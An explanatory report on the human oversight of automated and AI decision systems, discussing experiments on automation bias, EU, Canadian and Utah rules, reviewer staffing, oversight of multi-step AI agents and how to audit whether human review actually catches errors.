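Some errors can't be seen in a single file. If software slightly favours men, each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents this kind of discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

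The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants and do two tasks. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, to imitate a job, and also received money and chose how much to return, to imitate repaying a loan. The researchers then trained software to predict how well applicants had done on each task. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, with advice from the generic software, advice from the fair software, or no advice. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had performed well.

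The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic software, which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Those working alone tended to favour women and Germans. Those using the fair software no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. Those using the generic software discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. But the advice still reversed the direction of their gender bias, so the software's bias seems to have influenced their choices even though they often ignored its recommendations.

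The researchers also warned everyone who used the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This matters for laws that rely on making reviewers aware of a risk, although participants were rewarded for picking strong performers and not for being fair. In interviews with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would at least address that last complaint.

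### When the team does worse than the software alone

The result of a single experiment may be due to an unusual task. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by pooling many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

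Hedges' *g* allows results from such different tasks to be compared. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). On tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most automated decision systems do, the second figure was −0.27.

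The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same 73%-accurate AI for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so the AI would have done better without them. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

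Most of those systems were older, non-generative AI. There was also some reason to hope that the problem was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The two analyses' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but newer models haven't closed it.

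AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A more important limitation for auditors is that only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that software helps a person but not whether the person improves on the software, which is what an agency claims when it says that reviewers catch mistakes.

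Individual studies of language models have had different results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who could use the model may have rejected its good advice or not asked it the right questions.

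*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, published in January 2026, reports a trial with real consultations. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments and found none. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that laboratory results may exaggerate how readily doctors defer. But similar notes can't show what the physicians would have done if the chatbot had made a serious error. They might have caught it, or they might have been paying little attention to the chatbot.

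### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, draws a political conclusion from this kind of evidence. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let governments use algorithms for serious decisions if a person oversees them, which assumes that people can do this.
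2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
3. The policies therefore do little to prevent harm, but they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt.
4. When such a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green supports the claim about evidence by examining what the policies ask for. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, and an agency can avoid that restriction by adding a token reviewer. Others rely on human discretion, but people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges, for example, often depart from risk scores to detain more defendants. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means reviewers can override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that being able to override a system doesn't make people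 do it well, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

To show how blame shifts, Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the detective because they had chosen to use the system.

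Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. He doesn't favor letting the software decide alone. The agency would have to show that the use isn't one that should be banned outright, that the decision doesn't depend too much on individual discretion, and that rigorous tests support the algorithm's accuracy and fairness. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

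### How well the argument holds up

The use of laboratory subjects who aren't professionals may explain part of the problem, but not all of it. Many experiments use online crowdworkers, who have little at stake and no experience of the task, and the 2026 meta-analysis finds that crowdworkers benefit less from AI than other participants. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But the mammography study used radiologists, and the Joint Research Centre used people who work in recruitment and banking. Randomised trials in real workplaces would help more, and researchers have run one on bail decisions, but such trials are still uncommon.

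Some ways of organising the work also seem to improve detection. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. In the 2026 meta-analysis, results were better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis associates them with larger gains over people working alone. Both analyses compare different experiments, and the ones with explanations may have differed in other ways. Still, Green's second premise is best read as a claim about ordinary arrangements. He calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve them.

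Reviewers can also be useful without catching errors reliably. If the invented agency's reviewers caught only a fifth of 600 wrongful refusals, 120 people would receive money they were entitled to. Such review might be worth paying for if the reviewers rarely overturned correct decisions. But it would be a poor safeguard, and it wouldn't justify telling the public that a human catches the software's mistakes.

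Some people want a human reviewer for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, considers fairness to include accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. An applicant may want someone to hear her circumstances, give her an explanation she can understand, or take responsibility for the result. A reviewer could do all this without catching any more errors. These benefits seem real, and accuracy experiments don't measure them. But an agency can't use them to defend a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on a file and never speaks to the applicant. If review is meant to provide dignity or an explanation, the auditor should check whether applicants get it.

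The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that ineffective oversight leads governments to adopt flawed systems. Psychological experiments can't show what governments would have done without a human oversight rule. They might have abandoned the software or used it with no reviewer. Green gives good examples of officials using oversight as cover, such as the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm as precise and objective, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. But examples can't establish how often this happens. His proposed remedy still holds up fairly well, because an agency that relies on human review ought to have evidence that the review works, whatever the agency's motives.

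### What the AI Act can require about automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Because the article requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, a provider might conclude that a paragraph in the manual is enough to comply.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*, so in their view a provider has to find out whether its measures work. A warning alone seems inadequate, since the Joint Research Centre's participants received a very direct one and still discriminated in the direction the software suggested. But the text mentions only awareness, and courts may not give "effectively" as much weight as Laux and Ruschemeier hope.

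The duty also falls on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as reviewers' workload and whether anyone holds them accountable for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duties under Article 26 should extend to these causes, an interpretation they call plausible. It would also make practical sense, because a well-designed screen won't help a reviewer who has no time to look at it.

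The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion. A provider could try to comply by designing a system that encourages people to reject its output, and the additional errors would harm the deployer and the people it decides about.

Proving a breach would be hard because one bad decision rarely shows automation bias. The reviewer might have made the same mistake without the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and check the timestamps for signs of inattention. They suggest the "gold standard" might be to test a particular oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers will require something so expensive for every high-risk system.

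Even in a test, an auditor has to settle what counts as the right answer before calculating a catch rate. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider promises that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. This is unfair by the provider's standard, but the employer might reasonably say that a difference of one person proves nothing. An overseer who lets the result stand has either missed an error or made a sensible judgement, depending on whose standard applies.

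### Why an audit has to measure review where it happens

The experiments don't provide a typical catch rate that an auditor could apply to the invented agency. Given wrong advice, inexperienced radiologists rated a fifth of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones nearly half, while the most experienced readers in the aneurysm study weren't swayed at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. All three are likely to differ between a hospital experiment and a benefits office.

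The auditor has to test the agency's reviewers on the agency's own kinds of file, using the software and screen they normally use, at their normal pace. Their experience and training aren't enough to show how effective they are, and neither is the fact that radiologists did badly in a 2023 study. The test should measure how often the reviewers catch the software's errors and how often they override it by mistake, and compare their final decisions with what the software would have decided alone. If errors are much more common in the test than in daily work, the auditor should say so when reporting the result, because reviewers who meet an error every few files may be more alert than usual.

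The experiments still help auditors decide where to look. New staff deserve particular attention, as do reviewers who see the recommendation before forming their own view. Auditors should also rely on a favourable result only for the version of the software they tested. If the provider releases a more accurate model, reviewers will see fewer errors and may start to read less carefully.

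## Deciding which cases need a person and how many reviewers that takes

A lawmaker who writes a review requirement, or an organisation that applies one, should decide which files reviewers get before judging how well they check them, because even an excellent reviewer can't correct a decision she never sees. This choice also largely determines how many reviewers the organisation has to employ.

### Four rules for assigning cases

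The most thorough rule is to have a person decide every case, which gives a reviewer a chance to notice any mistake that shows in a file. But some mistakes, such as a slight preference for men, don't show in any single file. Reviewers also won't see people who never applied because an online eligibility checker wrongly showed them as ineligible.

The invented agency has a person decide only the adverse cases, which it counts as the 12,000 recommended refusals, so its reviewers never see a wrongful grant. That may be reasonable if wrongful refusals do the most harm, but this definition of "adverse" misses some harmful decisions. An applicant who gets £200 a month when she qualifies for £400 has lost income, but nobody looks at her file because the software records a grant. In a hospital, software that fails to mark a patient as urgent can do serious harm without refusing anything.

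Another rule has the software refer the cases it is uncertain about. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "handover" for people taking over when a system has failed or reached the limits of its competence, and distinguishes this from detecting errors in output that the system presents as normal. A referral rule provides only handover, so reviewers never see the cases in which the software is confident but wrong. Suppose a scanner misreads a monthly wage of £900 as £9,000. The recorded income is then far above the limit, so the software recommends refusal with near certainty and does not refer the case.

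If 450 of the agency's 600 wrongful refusals scored above the confidence threshold and were never referred to a reviewer, reviewers who corrected every mistake they saw would correct only 150, a catch rate of 25%. An auditor who checked only the referred files would find a catch rate of 100%. The auditor should also ask who sets the threshold, since a manager with a backlog can shorten the queue by lowering it.

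Finally, an organisation may have a person review a decision only when someone asks. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this "human intervention" and warns organisations not to confuse it with "human involvement", which happens while the decision is being made. Reviewers never see the errors that nobody complains about. An applicant may not understand the refusal letter, or may assume that the software was right. Someone who wrongly received a grant has little reason to ask for a review. Even a successful request comes after the refusal has taken effect, and by then the applicant may have missed a month's rent.

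An organisation can combine these rules and add a random sample of the remaining cases. A small sample misses most individual errors, but it can include any kind of error that is visible in a case file, including errors the system made with high confidence, and it lets the organisation estimate how common such errors are. Finding a bias against one group usually requires data on many decisions. Gaube and colleagues assign that work to a separate "systemic" layer of oversight, in which people study the system's results over days or weeks and change the system itself.

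### The staffing sum

The number of reviewers an organisation needs is the number of files multiplied by the time a proper reading takes, divided by the hours each reviewer can spend on cases. An auditor can therefore establish a shortage of reviewers before opening any files. Suppose each of the agency's two reviewers has 1,200 hours a year for casework, after leave, training and meetings. Together they have 2,400 hours for 12,000 refusals, or 12 minutes per refusal. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, the agency needs 4,000 hours, or 3.3 reviewers. Its two reviewers could properly read only 7,200 files, leaving 4,800 without a proper reading.

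The table shows the same calculation for all four rules, assuming that the software refers 3,000 uncertain cases and that one in ten refused applicants asks for a review.

| Who gets a human decision or review | Files a year | Hours at 20 minutes a file | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60,000 | 20,000 | 16.7 |
| Everyone the software would refuse | 12,000 | 4,000 | 3.3 |
| Cases the software refers as uncertain | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
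| Refused applicants who ask | 1,200 | 400 | 0.3 |

An agency with two reviewers could adopt either rule in the last two rows and read each file sent for review carefully, but at least 9,000 people a year would then receive a refusal that no human had seen.

The result depends heavily on the 20-minute figure. The agency shouldn't base this figure on its reviewers' current average, because if they are rushed, the standard will be too low. A better method is to time experienced caseworkers as they decide a random set of files from the original documents, with no queue waiting. Once reviewers are at work, the agency can check time logs to see whether they spend that long.

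An annual average can also hide busy months. If 2,000 refusals arrive in January and the two reviewers have 200 hours between them that month, they have six minutes for each refusal. The agency then has to let applicants wait, bring in trained help or accept worse reviews. It should make that choice in advance, because otherwise reviewers facing a growing queue will probably read faster.

### Canada's four impact levels

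Canada's federal government ties the need for a human decision to the harm that a system could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into use. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes the assessment as an online questionnaire with weighted questions about matters such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The score places the project at one of four levels, and the directive requires safeguards for that level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* states that adopting these safeguards doesn't lower the level, so a department can't use its appointment of human reviewers to justify a lower one.

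| Level | Likely impact | Human role | Outside experts consulted | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None required | None | None | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | None required | At least one | Documentation on the system | None |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Specific points for intervention; a human makes the final decision | At least one | Documentation and completed courses | Deputy head of the department |
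| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | Same as level III | At least two | Recurring courses, with a way to verify completion | Treasury Board |

At levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. These duties come from the April 2023 version of the directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains later draft amendments, so an auditor should check the table against the wording in force when the department made the audited decisions.

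The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, applies the directive to both full and partial automation, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. The directive covers even a tool that summarises a client's information for an officer who is deciding eligibility, whereas Colorado's law excludes tools that do only this. But the directive, which covers about 97 federal institutions, does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, or to systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them.

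The scheme's main weakness is the jump between levels II and III. One person might place the invented agency's software at level II because the agency can pay arrears after a mistaken refusal, while another might choose level III because arrears won't restore a home to an applicant who has already been evicted. Level II doesn't require a human to see any of the 12,000 refusals, but level III, read literally, requires a human to make the final decision in all 60,000 cases, including the grants. A few points on a questionnaire could therefore change the number of reviewers the agency needs from none to 17.

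The level is also set for the whole system rather than for each applicant. A system whose errors are usually easy to reverse will sometimes make one that isn't, and the human-role requirement at level II includes no way to identify that case. The table doesn't specify how long a level III or IV decision should take, so a department could formally meet the requirement with reviewers who have 30 seconds per file.

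### Utah's staged withdrawal of physicians

Canada sets the human role before a system starts work, while Utah is trying a scheme in which the human role shrinks as evidence builds up. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October that the state had approved a pilot by the company Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin.

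ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the pilot reaches 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. Before each reduction in oversight, Nolla needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and should have been sent to a physician at once.

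After the first 100 patients, a physician can correct a bad prescription but can no longer prevent it. That seems acceptable for an acne cream. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla's chief executive named redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that could injure someone within a week.

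Meeting the 95% target would be limited evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Agreement also depends on how carefully the physicians review. They are approving a prescription the AI has already written, so a physician who approves everything would produce perfect agreement and help Nolla reach the next stage. A second physician reduces this risk, but both may lean towards the AI's suggestion. Asking them to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice would give better evidence.

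The monthly sample will miss many errors. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A random 10% sample would include one of the ten on average, and about 35% of the time it would include none. The sample can still reveal a serious decline in quality over several months, but it does little to protect a particular patient. HealthDay reports that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Patients may take the name as a sign that a clinician has looked at their case.

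Utah's other pilots use stricter or more specific tests. Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before renewal, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The AI must also pass a case to a clinician if it detects certain risks, such as suicidality or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. These fixed triggers are safer than referral based only on the AI's confidence, although the AI still has to recognise the risk. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medication, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Counting by class is a good idea, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that the AI can renew asthma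 inhalers correctly.

### When an AI agent takes many steps

The four rules assume that the software produces one result for a person to accept or change. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often using other software. At the invented agency, an agent might read an application, look up the applicant's earnings, email her to ask for a missing payslip, close the file if she doesn't reply, and write the letter.

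Having a person approve each step soon becomes impractical. If the agent took 30 steps in each of 60,000 cases, reviewers would have to approve 1.8 million steps a year. At one minute each, that would take 30,000 hours and require 25 reviewers, more than the agency would need if its staff read every application themselves. The agency therefore has to choose which actions must wait for a person's approval.

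Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output from an agent's decisions and actions, and they place control at the moment of action. Under this approach, the agency's agent could look up earnings freely but would have to wait before sending a refusal. The UK's ICO takes a similar position in a call for evidence it opened in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data, and cites human approval of high-risk actions as one emerging approach.

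The ICO also wants organisations to assess the whole workflow, because a person's input at one point in a chain of machine decisions isn't necessarily meaningful involvement. If the agent looks up the wrong person's earnings at step four, a reviewer who approves the letter at step 30 may see a clear and consistent but false account. She needs the original documents as well as the agent's summary. Approval also can't catch omissions, such as the agent never emailing the applicant about a missing payslip. And if the agency treats closing a file as routine administration, the agent can deny someone an income by closing their file, without reaching the step called "refusal".

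### Whether people can keep overseeing agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent interrupts people for permission so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The record of its work is too long and arrives too fast for them to follow. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals may become training data for later agents.

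Much of their evidence on agents comes from programmers. Experienced developers, for example, have trusted an agent's plan to describe accurately what it would do, and assumed code was correct because it passed its tests. Benefits reviewers work differently, but they could easily take similar shortcuts, such as trusting a summary because it cites a document.

The best reply is that an organisation can ask for fewer approvals. Suppose the invented agency requires approval only for refusals, including files closed for missing documents. With 12,000 such cases, it again needs 3.3 reviewers. It could also have an expert spend an hour on each of 600 randomly chosen cases a year, checking everything the agent did from the application to the letter. That would take another half a reviewer. If the expert found serious errors in 12 of the 600, the agency could estimate that between about 1% and 3.5%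 of all its cases contained one, including cases in which no action had needed approval.

This reply works well against approval fatigue but much less well against the loss of skill. A reviewer who splits 12,000 mostly correct refusals with a colleague or two still gets little practice at finding errors. Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight, but they want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and deployers to rotate staff and preserve their expertise. The agency could have each reviewer decide some applications from start to finish without the agent. If it set aside 100 of each reviewer's 1,200 hours for this, it would need 3.6 reviewers for the refusals instead of 3.3.

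Nobody has yet shown that thresholds and sampling keep reviewers effective over several years. Utah's pilots may provide some evidence, but mainly about how often physicians agree with the AI. To learn whether the physicians stay alert, the state would also have to measure what they do when the AI is wrong.

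## Setting up the audit: scope, criteria and evidence

An auditor begins by listing the software that affects the decision. The organisation's own list of automated systems may be incomplete. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many UK organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead of automated decision-making. It is safer to ask what happens to an application between arrival and payment, and to list every program that handles it.

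### Every system that affects the decision

The invented agency's list would obviously include the software that recommends refusals. Suppose that a scanning program also reads the figures on the payslips beforehand, and that a data company sells the agency a score for how likely each applicant is to live at the address given. Both feed into the recommendation, and the reviewer may not know that either exists. The bought score could even be the most important item on the list, because under the SCHUFA judgment a score that largely determines the result is itself a decision.

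Auditors can easily miss components bought from suppliers. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, studied a different kind of audit, which checks whether software keeps working when conditions change. They drew 43 requirements from published research and showed them to 128 practitioners. In response to the practitioners' comments, they added a 44th, on external components and suppliers.

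The agency may also know very little about the system it bought. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) recommends keeping contracts, design specifications and details of suppliers, and ensuring that suppliers can be required to provide information. It describes an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and counted as protected intellectual property.

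The list should include software that picks people out for closer checks, even if it refuses nobody. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the country's tax authority to plan a check of its automated selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR and other rules.

### Following one case from input to effect

Next, the auditor follows a real application through these systems rather than relying on the agency's flowchart. Cobbe and colleagues point out that daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

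Suppose the agency pays a small emergency advance to people who are waiting for a decision, and the auditor picks an applicant whom the agency refused in March. Her case might look like this:

| Time | What happened | Who could have changed the result at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | The scanning program read her payslips | Nobody checked the figures |
| Monday 09:12 | The data company returned a low address score | Nobody at the agency could see how the company had calculated it |
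| Monday 09:13 | The software recommended refusal | Nobody |
| Monday 23:00 | An overnight program stopped her emergency advance | Nobody |
| Thursday 14:20 | A reviewer opened the file and confirmed the refusal | The reviewer |
| Thursday 18:00 | The system sent the refusal letter | The head of the unit, who can hold back a batch of letters |

On paper, the agency followed its rule that a person must confirm a refusal before it takes effect, since the refusal took effect on Thursday evening. But the applicant had already lost money on Monday at 23:00, almost three days before anyone saw her file. The auditor should record that as the time the decision first affected her.

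The auditor then asks who could have changed the result before that moment. People count only if they had the power to stop the payment and some reason to look at the case. An engineer could have switched off the overnight program, but no engineer had any reason to open this woman's file. The reviewer had both, but too late. So nobody was in a position to prevent the loss, however good the reviewers were.

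A single case follows only one route through the agency, so the auditor should also trace a grant, a file that the agency closed because a document was missing, and a refusal that a reviewer overturned. The overturned refusal shows whether an override takes effect, because a reviewer may click "grant" and never learn that the payment system did not act on it.

### Criteria that an organisation can fail

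A criterion is useful only if the auditor can describe in advance a result that would fail it. "Human review is robust" doesn't pass this test, because the agency could describe almost any arrangement as robust. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest a good form for claims about robustness, which have to specify the thing under assessment, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions, and the result that is good enough.

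The agency's claim in this form could be that reviewers working at their normal pace with the current version of the software correct at least 80% of wrong refusals and wrongly change no more than 1% of correct ones. If 600 of the 12,000 recommended refusals are wrong, reviewers who just meet this standard will correct 480 and leave 120 people wrongly refused. They will also wrongly grant 114 applications.

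None of the laws discussed earlier sets such a percentage, so the agency should propose one and explain, for example, why 120 wrongful refusals a year are acceptable and 200 would not be. If it proposes a catch rate of 20% and meets it, the auditor can report that the standard was very weak. The criterion should also set the number of test cases, because a reviewer who corrects 17 of 20 wrong refusals has a measured catch rate of 85%, but her true rate could plausibly be as low as 62%.

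The usual alternative is a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches and turns parts of Article 14 of the AI Act into sample checklist items. One item is that the overseer has received adequate training to understand the system's capacities and limitations. An auditor could quickly confirm this from a syllabus and an attendance sheet, even though the reviewers might still miss every wrong refusal.

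| Checklist item | Criterion with a result that would fail |
|---|---|
| Reviewers received training | Reviewers correct at least 80% of wrong refusals in a test |
| Reviewers may override the software | Every override in the sample changed the outcome, and none needed a manager's consent |
| Reviewers can open the applicant's documents | Reviewers opened the income documents before at least 95% of refusals |
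| The agency has enough reviewers | No reviewer's daily quota allows less than 20 minutes a file |
| A person confirms each refusal | In no sampled case did the applicant lose money before a person had decided |

Langer and colleagues see low cost as the main advantage of checklists. But a complete checklist is hard to write, because its items could cover anything from the skills a reviewer needs to the maximum length of a shift, in any amount of detail. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the checklist.

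Empirical testing, in their account, means having the overseers work with the system for a set time and measuring whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. It provides direct evidence of whether oversight works, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. An organisation might have to test again after a software update or a change of staff.

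The time this testing takes isn't obviously too much for an agency of this size. If both reviewers worked through 100 test files at 20 minutes each, they would spend about 67 hours, less than 3% of their combined time for casework. Preparing the files and settling the right answers would probably take longer. A firm with one part-time reviewer would find the testing much harder. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without compliance departments will hesitate to use AI at all if nobody can tell them what compliance means.

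One suggestion is to combine checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test if the checklist doesn't give clear enough results. But a checklist can give a clear result about the wrong thing. If an item on it is whether every reviewer attended the training, the answer may be a clear yes, and no test would follow, even though attendance doesn't show that the review works. It seems better to use the checklist to find arrangements that can't work, such as those where reviewers have no power to grant an application, and then to test every arrangement that passes. The auditor can also write down beforehand which changes would require a new test, such as a new model version or the replacement of one of two reviewers.

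Setting the criteria first also guards against a problem Langer and colleagues describe, that an organisation could justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible.

### What official guides and standards supply

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has written a practical guide to Article 14. Its most useful idea for an audit is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs so the organisation can see whether people notice. In AESIA's example, software for granting aid to families proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to mark it as wrong and give the correct range. AESIA also wants staff training to include an evaluation of what people learned.

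AESIA would have the provider build this mode and the deployer use it, both before launch and in training. It should run only in test environments, because a false output in live work could cause a real mistake. This precaution is sensible, but reviewers who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual. AESIA doesn't suggest how many errors a reviewer should catch. The auditor should choose the errors, since a provider that wants its product to look safe has a reason to pick easy ones.

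The guide isn't binding. AESIA revised it on 10 December 2025 and promised an update once the EU had approved the Digital Omnibus. The EU has since approved it, so an auditor should look for a newer edition.

ISO/IEC 42105 is a planned international standard with guidance on human oversight of AI systems. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), was open for public comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Until the final text appears, an auditor can use ideas from the draft but shouldn't say that an organisation complies with the standard.

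The European standards matter more in law. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, regulators must presume that a system that follows it meets the AI Act requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The contents list is promising, with separate clauses on overload, on testing for automation bias, and on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The clause on testing goes further than Article 14.

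A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging and went out for comment in May. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on the same subject, had reached its final draft, and that neither text was finished. For now, an auditor has to write the criteria and can cite these documents in support.

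### The minimum record for each case

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process "reviewable" if the organisation keeps the records needed to assess it, from the decision to buy a system through to the effects on people. They took the idea from English administrative law, where judges mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, and much less often whether it was the right decision. An official may take advice, for example, but can't hand the whole decision to someone else. By that standard, a reviewer may use the software's recommendation as advice but has to decide the case herself.

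For an audit of human review, the minimum record of each case should contain:

| Item | What to keep | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The recommendation, any score, and the version of the model | Reviewers may do well with one version and badly with the next |
| Screen | What the reviewer saw, including warnings, and in what order | A reviewer can't weigh a fact that the screen left out |
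| Documents | Which original documents the reviewer opened, and when | A summary may be wrong |
| Time | When the reviewer opened the file, paused and decided | The total alone may include a lunch break |
| Decision | The software's proposal and the reviewer's decision, as separate entries | Otherwise an override may leave no trace |
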